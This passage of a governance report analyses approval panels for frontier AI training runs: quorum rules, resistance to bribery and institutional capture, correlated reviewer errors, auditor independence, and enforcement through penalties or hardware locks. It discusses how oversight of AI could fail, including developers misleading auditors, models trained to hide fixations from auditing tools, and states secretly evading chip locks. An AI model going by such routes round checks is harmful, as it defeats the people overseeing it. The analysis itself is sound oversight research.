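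The panel of seven with listed groups of three shows the same gap on a smaller scale. If each signatory has a 10 percent chance of being compromised, independently of the others, the compromised members can approve a run alone 0.7 percent of the time, compared with 0.3 percent under simple majority and 2.6 percent under a three-of-seven quota. Against random compromise, the listed groups are therefore much closer to majority rule than to the small quota. But someone who can bribe exactly three members of their choice can get a run approved under either the listed groups or the small quota, though not under majority rule.

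In *Byzantine quorum systems* (1998), Malkhi and Reiter consider keeping a computer network's valid groups secret, because anyone who knows which failures a system was built to survive also knows which ones will break it. They suggest showing each user only a small fraction of the groups, but admit that this may obscure the weak points without securing them in any formal sense. Users who don't know the design also need larger overlaps between groups to get a reliable answer. An approval panel has even less use for secrecy, since developers and the public must be able to check that a permission is valid.

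Choosing the reviewing group at random for each application is more promising. On a panel of thirteen with thirteen groups of four, a briber who has bribed all four members of one group has a one-in-thirteen chance of that group being drawn. The briber can still wait for the draw and then approach the four people selected, so the vote should follow soon after the draw. A repeat application should go to the same group, so that an applicant can't reapply to get a new draw.

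### Overlaps that contain an honest signatory

When a panel can issue mutually exclusive permissions, overlapping coalitions help only if a shared member refuses to sign both, which a compromised member will not do. If up to c members may be compromised, every two coalitions must share at least c + 1 people to guarantee that they share an honest one.

Under a quota rule, two groups of t people share at least 2t − n, so t must be at least (n + c + 1)/2. *Notes on Theory of Distributed Systems* (2020) gives this as the simplest way to build such a system. For other rules with equal roles, the averaging argument gives a lower limit. A smallest approving coalition and its relabelled copies share a × a/n members on average, and now they must share at least c + 1, so

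a ≥ √((c + 1)n).

The lower limit for equal roles is the geometric mean of n and c + 1, and the lower limit for a quota is their arithmetic mean. The geometric mean of two different numbers is smaller than the arithmetic mean, but the gap narrows as the numbers get closer. On a panel of fifteen, withstanding one compromised signatory takes at least six signatures under equal roles and nine under a quota. Withstanding four takes at least nine under equal roles and ten under a quota. A designer who plans for more compromised signatories therefore gains less by giving up interchangeable votes.

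A panel of eleven reaches the lower limit. With the seats numbered 0 to 10 around a circle, the groups that can approve are {1, 3, 4, 5, 9} and its ten other rotations. Each clockwise distance from one to ten occurs exactly twice within a group (in the first, seats 3 and 4 are one step apart, as are 4 and 5). Any two groups therefore share exactly two members. For example, the next rotation, {2, 4, 5, 6, 10}, shares seats 4 and 5 with the first. If one signatory is compromised, any two groups still have an honest member in common. Approval takes the signatures of all five members of one group. A quota that accepts any signatories would have to require seven, because two groups of six out of eleven may share only one person.

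Allowing approval with five signatures instead of seven has several drawbacks. Only 11 of the 462 possible groups of five can approve, so if signatures arrive from whoever is available, it may take eight before the run passes. Any four neighbors, such as seats 1 to 4, can block every run, whereas blocking under the quota takes any five members. And a briber can get a run approved by bribing five people instead of seven.

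The panel also has to give up the majority fallback, which would let groups of six approve when no listed group agreed, because some of those groups share only one member with another approving coalition. No neutral rule without ties can guarantee an overlap of more than one member. If one person leaves an approving coalition that needs all its members, the rest can no longer force an approval, so that person and everybody outside the coalition can together prevent one. Under a neutral rule without ties, any group that can prevent an approval can also force one. That person and the outsiders therefore form another approving coalition, which shares only that person with the first.

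A designer who fears double signing must therefore let some divided votes end without a decision, which in practice means refusal. Without the fallback, two designs from earlier in the report need fewer signatures than a quota for the same protection. On the panel of 25, any two row-and-column groups share at least two people, one where the first group's row crosses the second's column and one where the second's row crosses the first's column. This design needs nine signatures to withstand one compromised signatory, while a quota needs fourteen. On the panel of fifteen with binary labels, any two coalitions of seven share three members and so withstand two compromised signatories, while a quota needs nine signatures to do the same. However, some groups of three on this panel, such as the members labelled 0001, 0010 and 0011, can block every run.

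Double signing is a realistic worry where governments are the signatories. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) studies AI chips with a built-in processor that enforces internationally agreed rules. In the basic design, every approving state must sign a change to the rules, and each set of rules expires after a few months unless some fraction of the states extends it. After all the states sign a stricter set, a few of them could secretly extend the old one and keep using it in some of their data centers. The chips there could not detect that stricter rules existed.

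Everyone who signs the secret extension has also signed the stricter rules, so the overlap is as large as the group needed for an extension. Requiring a larger group makes a secret extension harder, but it also lets fewer signatories block any extension. With three approving states and a majority needed, any two can approve an extension, or refuse it and make demands of the third. As another remedy, Aarne and Petrie suggest keeping each state's signing key inside a device that numbers every signature and will not produce two that conflict. If this worked, even a compromised signatory could not sign both the stricter rules and the secret extension, so an overlap of one signatory would be enough. They leave the details to further research.

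### Machines that lie

Computer scientists call a fault Byzantine if the faulty machine may do anything, including lie, rather than just stop working. Malkhi and Reiter's paper was the first study of quorum systems for such faults. It treats data with digital signatures separately from data without them.

If the data are signed, a faulty machine can suppress a message but cannot alter it without detection. Two quorums then need only one honest machine in common, which an overlap of c + 1 guarantees when at most c machines are faulty. If the data are unsigned, the overlap must be at least 2c + 1 so that honest machines form a majority of it. An approval panel should have its members sign their approvals so that anyone can check them. A panel of fifteen would then need a quota of nine to tolerate two compromised members. It would need ten if outsiders had to rely on what members said the panel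 had decided.

Malkhi and Reiter also require that faulty machines cannot stop the system by refusing to answer, so at least one quorum must always consist entirely of honest machines. The quota t can therefore be at most n − c. The overlap requires t to be at least (n + c + 1)/2, and t can satisfy both limits only if n is greater than 3c. A panel of fifteen can meet both requirements with up to four compromised members if its quota is ten or eleven. A panel willing to let compromised members block runs can demand a larger overlap, up to the entire panel if approval must be unanimous.

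All of this assumes that any c members might be compromised. Malkhi and Reiter point out that an attacker may take over machines in one organization together, and that the same break-in may work on every machine with the same hardware and software. They therefore let the designer list the sets of machines that might fail together, which I'll call suspect sets. These sets can differ in size.

Malkhi and Reiter state that a system can meet both requirements exactly when no three suspect sets together cover all the machines. Suppose three sets do cover them all, and the first refuses to answer on one occasion and the second on another. The quorum used on the first occasion lies outside the first set, and the quorum used on the second lies outside the second set, so every machine in both quorums belongs to the third set. The overlap may therefore contain no honest machine. *Symmetry all the way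 down* (2026) explains that when the condition holds, each quorum can consist of all the machines outside one suspect set.

Martin Hirt and Ueli Maurer proposed a similar condition, with two sets instead of three, for multiparty computation, in which several parties calculate a joint result without trusting one another or any outsider. Earlier protocols were secure if fewer than half of the parties cheated, or fewer than a third in a harder setting. According to *Multiparty computation unconditionally secure against Q^2 adversary structures* (Smith and Stiglic, 2018), Hirt and Maurer replaced "fewer than half" in 1997 with the condition that no two suspect sets together include everyone, and "fewer than a third" with the same condition for three sets.

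An approval panel can stop every suspect set from approving alone and from blocking alone exactly when it meets the condition for two sets, that no two suspect sets together include everyone on the panel. Suppose two suspect sets, X and Y, do include everyone. If X cannot block a run, the people outside X can approve it, and since they all belong to Y, Y can approve it alone. Every possible rule therefore lets X block or Y approve. If no two suspect sets include everyone, then any two of the groups formed by removing one suspect set from the panel have a member in common. By the lemma of Bartholdi and colleagues, there is then a neutral rule under which each of those groups can approve a run, and under that rule no suspect set can approve or block alone.

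### Fifteen signatories from five institutions

Suppose five institutions each appoint three signatories, and approval requires two of the three signatures in at least four institutions. Within an institution, two people can approve, two can block, and any two approving pairs share at least one person. Among the institutions, four can approve, two can block, and any two approving groups share at least three institutions. Malkhi, Reiter and Wool (2019) prove in *The Load and Availability of Byzantine Quorum Systems* that these numbers multiply when one rule is nested inside another. The combined rule therefore takes eight people to approve (a = 8) and four to block (b = 4), and any two approving groups share at least three people.

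| Rule | Smallest approving coalition (a) | Smallest blocking coalition (b) | Institutions needed to approve alone | Guaranteed overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any 5 of 15 | 5 | 11 | 2 | 0 |
| Any 8 of 15 | 8 | 8 | 3 | 1 |
| Any 10 of 15 | 10 | 6 | 4 | 5 |
| 2 of 3 in three institutions | 6 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 of 3 in four institutions | 8 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| 1 of 3 in all five institutions | 5 | 3 | 5 | 0 |
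| 2 of 3 in all five institutions | 10 | 2 | 5 | 5 |

If five institutions have three signers each, a joint approval rule could require any five of the fifteen signatures, or it could be nested and require one signature from each institution. Both rules need five signatures, but two institutions could meet the first by themselves, with three signatures from one and two from the other, while the nested rule needs every institution to take part. A simple quota would have to be thirteen to prevent four institutions from approving alone. If the danger is that whole institutions will fail, the nested rule gives the same protection as a quota of thirteen but requires only five signatures.

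The nested rule gives no such protection against a briber who approaches individuals. Five bribes are enough under either rule, though under the nested rule the briber must find one willing person in each institution. The nested rule also lets any institution block every run, and its guaranteed overlap is zero because two approvals can come from entirely different people in the same five institutions. It suits a panel whose permissions never conflict and that would rather delay a run than let a faction approve it.

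Requiring two signatures from each institution ensures that any two approvals overlap, since two pairs drawn from the same three people always share someone. Requiring this of all five institutions, however, takes ten signatures and lets two people in one institution block a run. Requiring it of any four is a reasonable compromise. That takes eight signatures, the same as a simple majority, but three captured institutions can no longer approve a run. Any two approvals also share at least three people from three different institutions, so at least one of them is honest even if two whole institutions are compromised. A quota that ignored institutions would need eleven signatures to give the same guarantee, because it would have to withstand any six compromised people. The drawback of the four-institution rule is that two institutions can block a run, as can four people if they include two from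 each of two institutions.

By contrast, two of three in three institutions offers little protection against compromise. As under simple majority, three institutions can approve alone and the overlap is one, but a briber needs only six people instead of eight. Its only advantage is the smaller quorum.

How much these differences matter depends on how signatories become compromised. If each person independently has a 5 percent chance of being compromised, the compromised members can approve a run alone about once in 5.5 million cases under eight-of-fifteen, and about once in 17,000 under one of three in all five institutions. If instead each *institution* has a 5 percent chance of being captured, and capture compromises all three of its signatories, the odds are about 1 in 860 under eight-of-fifteen and about 1 in 3.2 million under the nested rule. Neither rule is safer in general, so a designer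 has to judge which kind of failure is more likely.

Seats in one institution probably tend to fail together. Aarne and Petrie note that a state with several votes could give them to independent representatives, but would have an incentive to make them vote as a bloc. An institution's director has the same incentive and can reward or dismiss the three signatories. If each director decides all three votes, the panel in effect has five members. The extra seats still help when someone is ill, and requiring two signatures stops an outsider from winning an institution's approval with a single bribe.

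Malkhi and Reiter take this idea further in an example where machines form clusters and at most one cluster is faulty at a time. They treat each cluster as a single machine, represented by one fixed member. With five clusters, four representatives are enough for a quorum, and any two quorums share three members. An approval panel could likewise name one signatory per institution and require four signatures instead of eight. The panel would lose its protection against individual bribes, and the other ten signatories would have no role in approvals.

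The signatories may also disagree about who is compromised. Aarne and Petrie expect that if states decide by vote, each major power will worry that the others will combine against it, for example by slowing down a type of chip that it uses more than they do. They could do this without anyone being bribed. Major powers would therefore press for a veto, but a state that did not know whether it would be the target might accept being outvoted to guard against any one state gaining too much power. Scientific institutions have less at stake, but two that compete for the same grants could have similar suspicions.

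### What makes institutions independent

The figure of 1 in 3.2 million assumes that the five institutions fail independently. If there is a 1 percent chance that something captures all five together, the true figure is at least 1 in 100 under any voting rule. Beyond a certain point, a designer therefore gains more by making the institutions more independent of each other than by adjusting the quorum.

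The suspect sets are a practical way to check for this. Each funder, appointing authority and shared source of information defines a set of signatories who might fail together. Suppose a foundation pays for institutions 1, 2 and 3, and a ministry appoints the heads of 3, 4 and 5. Together, the two sets include all five institutions on the panel, so under any rule the foundation's institutions can block approval or the ministry's can approve alone. Likewise, the ministry's can block approval or the foundation's can approve alone. Requiring one of three signatories from each of the five institutions would prevent either side from approving alone, but either could then block approval.

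Money is the most familiar link. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue that an auditor's pay should not depend on its findings. They add that this is not enough, because the auditor may still expect a favorable report to bring more work or continued access. In other industries, regulators and professional bodies have treated a client as a threat to independence if it provides more than 10 or 15 percent of an audit firm's annual fees. AI auditors may find these limits hard to meet because there are so few frontier developers. For example, an institution paid equally by six developers would get nearly 17 percent of its fees from each.

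A common fund, like the one Rosenbacke and colleagues propose for supervisors inside the laboratories, would stop any single developer from threatening an institution's income. But if all five institutions depended on the fund, whoever controlled it could pressure all fifteen signatories. The contributors should therefore have no say in how the money is divided, and the amounts should be fixed for several years at a time. Some institutions could also have their own income, as a university or national laboratory does.

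Many experts on frontier AI own shares in the companies they would have to judge. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from directly holding shares in a company they audit, but would let other team members hold them if they disclose it. Banning everyone from holding shares might leave too few qualified people, and former employees of a private company may be unable to sell their shares quickly. An approval panel needs only fifteen signatories, so it can apply the stricter rule to them and require only disclosure from their technical staff.

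A second link forms when a developer chooses its own assessor. Letting companies choose their own auditors has caused recurring problems elsewhere, according to Brundage and colleagues, and the Enron scandal helped lead the United States to create a board that oversees the auditors of public companies. AI currently has little protection of this kind. Developers generally negotiate a separate confidential contract with each outside assessor, and sometimes the public does not learn who the assessor was. Standard terms would make it harder for a developer to shop around for a lenient assessor.

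Influencing who fills the seats on a panel is the equivalent of shopping around. If one minister appointed all fifteen signatories, a new minister could replace them all after a single election, and dividing them among five institutions would offer little protection. Different bodies could appoint the five groups for staggered terms, and nobody should be able to dismiss a signatory for an unwelcome vote. An oversight board that could revoke the credentials of all five institutions would need similar limits, because anyone who controlled the board could otherwise control the whole panel.

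People also move between the institutions and the companies. Brundage and colleagues recommend waiting periods in both directions, but concede that long ones might exclude too many of the few available experts. They suggest that a developer's recent employees could work on a narrow technical part of an audit without leading it. They also expect auditors to rely heavily on specialist subcontractors for the next few years, since few organizations have all the necessary skills. This is a serious danger for a panel, because if all five institutions hired the same firm to test whether a model could help make a biological weapon, one compromised firm could mislead every signatory, even under a rule that required all five to approve.

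The same can happen without a subcontractor if every institution relies on the developer's own safety report. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance. At the lower levels, auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them, and they can rule out significant deception by the company only at the highest. As of January 2026, the best existing practice reached the first level, and the top two were not yet feasible. So a developer that could deceive one institution could probably deceive all five with the same documents, without bribing anyone.

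At least some of the institutions should therefore run their own tests on the model, using methods they have chosen and the developer has not seen. They should also record their conclusions before reading one another's. Giving several outside bodies deep access to a frontier model makes theft more likely, so a developer will prefer to admit one testing team and let the other institutions read its report. Limited access on the developer's premises, under strict confidentiality, would reduce this risk. It would cost more than a shared report, but without some separate testing, all five institutions on the panel would be relying on one team's results.

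## How often honest reviewers would approve the wrong thing

A panel with no compromised members can still approve an unsafe run or refuse a safe one, because honest signatories sometimes misjudge evidence. A higher quota makes wrongful approvals rarer but wrongful refusals more common, so the right quota depends on how often signatories make each mistake and how much harm each does.

Suppose that fifteen signatories err independently, and that each approves an unsafe run with probability 0.2 and a safe run with probability 0.9. These figures are illustrative, and independence is the assumption most likely to be false.

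### The two errors under each rule

The chance that exactly k signatories approve an unsafe run is C(15, k) × 0.2^k × 0.8^(15 − k), where C(15, k) is the number of ways to choose k people from fifteen. The chances of zero, one, two, three and four approvals are 3.5, 13.2, 23.1, 25.0 and 18.8 percent, which add up to 83.6 percent. A five-of-fifteen panel therefore approves an unsafe run the remaining 16.4 percent of the time. The chance of eight or more approvals is 0.42 percent, and the chance of ten or more is 0.01 percent. For a safe run, 0.9 and 0.1 replace 0.2 and 0.8.

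The probability for a nested rule is calculated in two steps. In an institution with three signatories, at least two approve an unsafe run with probability 3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.104. At least four of five such institutions then approve it with probability 5 × 0.104^4 × 0.896 + 0.104^5, or 0.05 percent. If the rule instead requires only one signature from each of the five institutions, each institution supplies one with probability 1 − 0.8³ = 0.488, and all five do with probability 0.488^5, or 2.8 percent.

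| Rule | Smallest approving coalition (a) | Chance of approving an unsafe run | Chance of refusing a safe run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any 5 of 15 | 5 | 16.4% | under 0.001% |
| 1 of 3 in all five institutions | 5 | 2.8% | 0.5% |
| 2 of 3 in three institutions | 6 | 1.0% | 0.02% |
| Any 8 of 15 | 8 | 0.42% | 0.003% |
| 2 of 3 in four institutions | 8 | 0.05% | 0.7% |
| Any 9 of 15 | 9 | 0.08% | 0.03% |
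| Any 10 of 15 | 10 | 0.01% | 0.2% |

The size of the smallest coalition that can approve a run is a poor predictor of how often honest reviewers would approve an unsafe one. Five signatures can be enough under both of the first two rules, but the nested rule lets through about a sixth as many unsafe runs as the other, because only 243 of the 3,003 possible groups of five include someone from every institution.

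The third column gives the chance that an unsafe run is approved. The chance that an approved run is unsafe also depends on the share of applications that are unsafe. If that share is one in ten, about 1.8 percent of approved runs would be unsafe under five-of-fifteen, and 0.05 percent under eight-of-fifteen.

### When one favorable opinion is enough

If any one signatory could approve a run alone, the panel would approve 1 − 0.8^15, or 96.5 percent, of unsafe runs. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes this problem for any group whose members can each act alone. In its model, everyone wants what is best for all and estimates an action's value with a random error. The person with the highest estimate decides, and the highest of many estimates is usually too high. If the action's true value is one standard deviation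 of that error below zero, the chance that someone in a group of four goes ahead is about 50 percent. One example is Thomas Austin, a grazier who released a dozen or two rabbits in Australia in 1859 because he thought they could do little harm.

Under a t-of-n quota, the outcome depends on the t-th most favorable opinion. With eight of fifteen, that is the middle opinion, so a few wild overestimates don't matter. With five of fifteen, a milder bias toward approval remains. Unanimity reverses the bias because the outcome depends on the least favorable opinion. If each signatory independently had a 10 percent chance of rejecting a safe run, the panel would refuse 1 − 0.9^15, or 79 percent, of safe runs.

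Developers without a joint panel are in a similar position. In April 2026, while Anthropic was withholding its Mythos model from the public, OpenAI released a version of GPT-5.5. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* describes that version as about as capable of cyberattacks as Mythos, or slightly less so. OpenAI relied on safeguards to block the most dangerous uses, so the release was not necessarily a mistake. But a model of that strength reached the public because one of the two companies thought it acceptable.

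Bostrom and colleagues suggest several remedies, including a majority vote, which came close to the best possible result in their simulation of five people. They also consider the objection that mavericks have often been right, as many would say of Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers. The equivalent on an approval panel would be a valuable run whose merits only a few signatories can see. A small quorum would allow that run, but also many unsafe runs that a few signatories had misjudged.

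Signatories who understand the rule may also change how they vote. Under five-of-fifteen, a signature matters only when exactly four others approve and ten refuse, and those ten refusals are a reason to hesitate before signing. Under unanimity, it matters only when the other fourteen have all approved, so a signatory with doubts may sign anyway. The 16.4 percent figure may therefore overstate the danger of the small quorum, and calculations that assume fixed error rates may overstate how well unanimity protects. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* applies this reasoning, which comes from Feddersen and Pesendorfer's work on juries, to the unilateralist's curse. It concludes that rational people would correct for much of the bias but would still do far better with a majority vote.

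### How costs and base rates set the quota

The classic argument for majority decisions is the jury theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose an odd number of independent voters are each right with the same probability, above one half. *Majority Voting and the Condorcet's Jury Theorem* (2020) proves that the majority is then more likely to be right as the group grows, with a probability that approaches certainty. If both answers are equally likely beforehand, no other rule makes fewer mistakes. *On the probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (2021) argues that one should not assume voters are right more often than not without specific evidence of their competence.

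An approval panel has to allow for two further facts, that a wrongful approval may cost more than a wrongful refusal, and that unsafe applications may be rare. Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, combine them in one number, β. Adapted to training runs, it is

β = (share of runs that are unsafe × cost of approving one) ÷ (share that are safe × cost of refusing one).

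The panel should approve when its votes are at least β times as likely for a safe run as for an unsafe one. An approval is 0.9/0.2 = 4.5 times as likely for a safe run, and a refusal is 0.8/0.1 = 8 times as likely for an unsafe run. Eight approvals and seven refusals therefore give a ratio of 4.5^8 ÷ 8^7, or 0.08, which means this result is about twelve times as likely for an unsafe run. Changing one refusal to an approval multiplies the ratio by 36, so nine approvals give 2.9, ten give 104 and eleven give about 3,700.

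If β is 1, the best quota is nine, one more than a majority, because these signatories are more prone to approve unsafe runs than to refuse safe ones. If one run in ten is unsafe and approving it does fifty times as much harm as refusing a safe one, β is (0.1 × 50) ÷ 0.9 = 5.6 and the best quota is ten. The panel's mistakes in a thousand applications would then do as much harm as 2.6 wrongful refusals. The figure would be about 820 with a quota of five, 21 with eight, 4.2 with nine and 11.5 with eleven. A quota of five would be best only if β were below about two millionths.

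Sah and Stiglitz show more generally that a panel needs a larger quota when it faces worse proposals or has more members, though the quota should grow by less than the membership. If members make both kinds of mistake equally often, the best quota moves toward a simple majority as they become more reliable. A designer who distrusts the reviewers should therefore require more signatures if β is above 1 and fewer if it is below 1. *The Optimal Decision Rule for Fixed-Size Committees in Dichotomous Choice Situations* (Ben-Yashar and Nitzan, 1997) derives the optimal rule in a more general setting that covers several earlier results.

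A panel should also publish its vote count. In an example from *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026), fourteen advisers are each right 70 percent of the time. Their majority is right 93.8 percent of the time overall, but only 84.5 percent of the time when they split eight to six. A run that barely meets the quota likewise deserves less confidence than the panel's average record suggests, and the panel could reasonably ask for closer monitoring.

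### Why it is hard to improve on counting votes

When signatories are equally reliable and independent, the strength of the evidence from their votes depends only on how many approve. Ten approvals are equally strong evidence whether they come from all five institutions or from the members of two and a few others. A rule that allows one run but refuses another with more approvals therefore allows the run with weaker evidence behind it.

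A rule that requires two of three signatures in at least four of the five institutions can approve a run with eight signatures and reject one with eleven. Eight are enough if four institutions give two each, although that vote is about twelve times as likely for an unsafe run as for a safe one. Eleven are not enough if three institutions approve unanimously and the other two give one signature each, although that vote is about 3,700 times as likely for a safe run as for an unsafe one. Requiring any ten signatures reduces both errors. It approves 0.01 percent of unsafe runs instead of 0.05 percent, and 99.8 percent of safe runs instead of 99.3 percent.

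The small overlapping coalitions have the same weakness. The panel of seven with listed groups of three approves an unsafe run 5.1 percent of the time and refuses a safe one 0.7 percent of the time, compared with 3.3 and 0.3 percent under simple majority. A designer who gives up interchangeable votes therefore loses accuracy, and needs a reason outside this calculation to do so, such as deliberate collusion or errors that signatories share.

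Known differences in ability would be another reason for unequal votes. In *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* (1982), Nitzan and Paroush look for the best neutral rule when members share a goal but differ in skill. *Ranking of weighted majority rules* gives the answer as a weighted majority in which a member who is right with probability p gets a weight of log(p/(1 − p)). One signatory who is right 90 percent of the time would then outweigh five who are right 60 percent of the time, because odds of 9 exceed the five's combined odds of 1.5^5, or about 7.6. Such weights would give up equal roles as well as anonymity. A panel that judges a handful of runs a year would also struggle to estimate the weights, because it rarely finds out whether a run it refused was safe.

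### When signatories rely on the same evidence

Suppose all fifteen signatories read the developer's safety evaluation, and for 5 percent of unsafe runs it misleads them all into approving. In the other 95 percent they err independently, as before. If x is the chance of a wrongful approval under independence, the new chance is 0.05 + 0.95x, which is at least 5 percent even if approval must be unanimous. It is 20.6 percent for a quota of five, 5.4 percent for eight and 5.01 percent for ten.

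When reviewers' errors were independent, raising the quota from eight to ten cut wrongful approvals by a factor of 37. When reviewers share an evaluation that may mislead them, the same change removes less than a tenth of wrongful approvals. Making the shared evaluation half as likely to mislead would remove nearly half. Sah and Stiglitz remark that an organization could easily reach perfect decisions if evaluations cost nothing, but this holds only if each new evaluation's errors are independent of the others'.

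Now suppose each institution runs its own evaluation, and each evaluation independently has a 5 percent chance of misleading all three of that institution's signatories about an unsafe run. The panel approves an unsafe run 0.36 percent of the time if approval takes any ten of the fifteen signatories, and 0.22 percent of the time under the nested rule, which takes two of the three signatories in each of four institutions. A little correlation within institutions is therefore enough for the nested rule to produce fewer wrongful approvals than the quota of ten. But it still refuses more safe runs than that quota, and a quota of eleven cuts wrongful approvals further, to 0.10 percent, while refusing 1.3 percent of safe runs. The nested rule is the best of the three only if β is between about 3.6 and 4.5. Honest mistakes alone are therefore a weak reason to choose it, and most of its value lies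 in resisting captured institutions.

Real errors will often overlap without being identical. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, model each reviewer's judgment as partly a common factor and partly the reviewer's own. They call the common factor's share of the variation ρ. If each reviewer is right with probability p, the error of an unlimited majority panel is

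Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p) ÷ √ρ),

where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard bell-curve variable falls below z. With p = 0.8 and ρ = 0.6, the result is 14 percent, so even a panel of thousands would remove less than a third of one reviewer's 20 percent error.

A higher quota still reduces wrongful approvals in this model, but it increases wrongful refusals. If an unlimited panel required approval from two thirds of its members instead of half, wrongful approvals would fall from 14 to 7.5 percent. Wrongful refusals of safe runs, which each reviewer approves with probability 0.9, would rise from 4.9 to 9.6 percent.

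The alternative is to choose reviewers who make different mistakes. *More, better or different?* (2024) discusses a version of the jury theorem in which positive correlation lowers the accuracy a group can guarantee and negative correlation raises it. It also considers whether choosing jurors with different moral outlooks could reduce correlation. For a panel judging technical risk, differences in test methods and professional backgrounds would probably matter more.

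### How reliable are expert judgments about AI safety?

Nobody has run a trial in which experts approve or refuse frontier training runs and later learn whether they were right. The nearest recent evidence comes from *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), which tested research judgment. Ten AI safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored 135 research proposals written by an AI model. Four researchers scored each proposal from 1 to 5 on their own, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

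At first, the researchers' preferences between two proposals matched those of colleagues outside their pair only 53 percent of the time, when chance would give 50. Discussion alone did not raise the overall figure, which was 49 percent afterwards. Agreement was higher in easier cases. It was 68 percent among judgments that researchers held with strong confidence after discussion. Baig and colleagues then kept 92 pairs of proposals with a clear gap in scores and estimate agreement on those at 77 percent. A stricter measure, available for only 50 of those pairs, gives 83 percent.

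Agreement rates can be roughly converted into accuracy. Two people who are each right 80 percent of the time and err independently agree in 0.8² + 0.2² = 68 percent of cases. By the same calculation, 53 percent agreement corresponds to being right about 62 percent of the time. If signatories were only that accurate on both safe and unsafe runs, a fifteen-member panel that needed eight votes to approve a run would approve 17 percent of unsafe runs and refuse 17 percent of safe ones. Requiring ten votes would cut approvals of unsafe runs to 2.3 percent, but the panel would then refuse more than half of the safe runs.

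The conversion probably makes approval panels look worse than they would be, since signatories would have more time and would judge evidence about a model rather than the promise of a research idea. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* calculated that the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal. More reading time would help with the 17 percent of disagreements in recorded discussions that arose because somebody had misread the text. It would help less with the 23 percent that came from different expectations about matters such as how well a technique would generalize, and the 21 percent that came from different views of what makes a proposal valuable.

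AI reviewers can't yet replace human ones. The best model that Baig and colleagues tested, Anthropic's Fable 5, matched the researchers' labels 60 percent of the time, and the other models were statistically indistinguishable from chance. Two of those, Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol, were among the best on general tests of AI agents. Models do better where answers are easier to check, but they tend to be wrong on the same questions. Li and Hai collected 174,384 votes from 28 language models on whether claims, mathematical solutions, programs and answers were correct. The correlation ρ was about 0.6 for open-weight models from different families. For repeated runs of the same model, the median was 1.00, so asking one model several times helped very little.

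Li and Hai also used half of the test items to choose a voting threshold and the other half to check it. Accounting for the relative severity of the two errors cut the average loss from 60.25 under majority voting to 52.50. Accounting for correlation as well cut it to 50.77, a worthwhile reduction that still left most of the loss.

### How independent are the evaluations?

Many outside assessments of AI systems rest on evidence that the developer chose to disclose. According to Brundage and colleagues, most rely on public information and publicly available products, and developers that grant deeper access can strongly influence what assessors examine, when they examine it, and what they publish.

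Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from an industry body of frontier developers, describes how outside assessors can either confirm a developer's work, by repeating its tests or reviewing its reasoning, or apply their own methods. Repeating tests often reveals coding mistakes, biased scoring or results that depend on small changes in wording. But if a test is badly designed, repeating it exactly reproduces the bad design. The Forum also reports that few organizations can do rigorous assessments and that the lack of technical standards makes their results hard to compare.

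Separate teams can share a blind spot through their tools. An activation oracle is a language model trained to read another model's internal activity and answer questions about it. MINT Research's *Alignment and Control* (2026) describes an experiment by Fornasiere and colleagues, who gave some models a fixation on Italian food and others a fixation on military submarines, then built oracles from them. Each oracle tended to miss the fixation of the model it was built from but catch the other. Twenty more models, each hiding a secret word, showed the same pattern. If all five institutions used an auditing tool built from the model under review, they could all miss the same fault, however carefully each worked.

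Better separation is technically possible. In August 2026, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) reported a test of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in which Google could not see the questions and AVERI could not see the model's weights. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) explains that both parties first approved the code, and the encrypted questions and weights were then combined inside secure hardware. Only AVERI decrypted and graded the answers. The Singapore AI Safety Institute ran a separate evaluation with its own private questions. Flash-Lite is a small model, far from the frontier, and the AVERI test used one existing set of safety prompts, so the method is still unproven for the long, open-ended testing that a frontier run would need. But because a developer cannot train a model to pass questions the developer has never seen, the method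 does remove one way every signatory could be wrong at once.

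## Putting the rule into force and keeping it working

A panel's refusal stops a training run only if the developer obeys it or cannot go ahead without permission. Laws and contracts can penalize disobedience. Cryptography could instead make the chips, or the model's weights, unusable until enough signatories have signed.

### Penalties and locks

A statute or contract can put any approval rule into force, including one that counts refusals, and courts can settle what an unclear rule means. But courts usually act after a breach. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* uses a standard condition for deterrence: the chance of detection times the loss from getting caught must exceed the expected gain. If a secret run would earn a developer $2 billion and has a one-in-four chance of being detected, the penalty must exceed $8 billion.

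Regulators also have to tell cheating from malfunction. A mismatch in the records may come from a secret run, a memory error or a bug in the checking software. Penalties stop deterring developers if they can always blame a fault, but the arrangement soon collapses if regulators treat every fault as a violation. Cankaya wants both sides to agree beforehand on a procedure that requires increasing disclosure until the cause is clear.

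A technical lock on a model's weights can prevent a breach before it happens. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a system for developers who send their weights to a customer's servers, where they otherwise have no technical way to enforce a contract. The weights stay encrypted until the servers prove that they meet conditions the developer has signed. A panel could sign those conditions instead of the developer. The public demonstration uses synthetic evidence rather than evidence from real chips, and a valid signature cannot show whether someone has stolen a copy of the signing key.

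Between rival states, locks have a further drawback. Aarne and Petrie compare agreements that only verify what chips are doing with agreements that lock chips so they cannot do forbidden work. Locks prevent any state from suddenly withdrawing. But a state that had secretly broken its own locks could refuse to sign any change that freed its rivals' chips, and would gain a lead while they looked for a way around theirs. Verification alone lets each side respond to a breach at once, so Aarne and Petrie think it would probably be more stable, provided it is enough to address the dangers. In their simple two-state model, if winning an AI race is worth 1.5 times as much as keeping the present balance and whoever defects first wins 75 percent of the time, both states do better to keep the agreement when a race carries more than roughly a 10 percent chance of catastrophe.

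### How ten signatures become a permission

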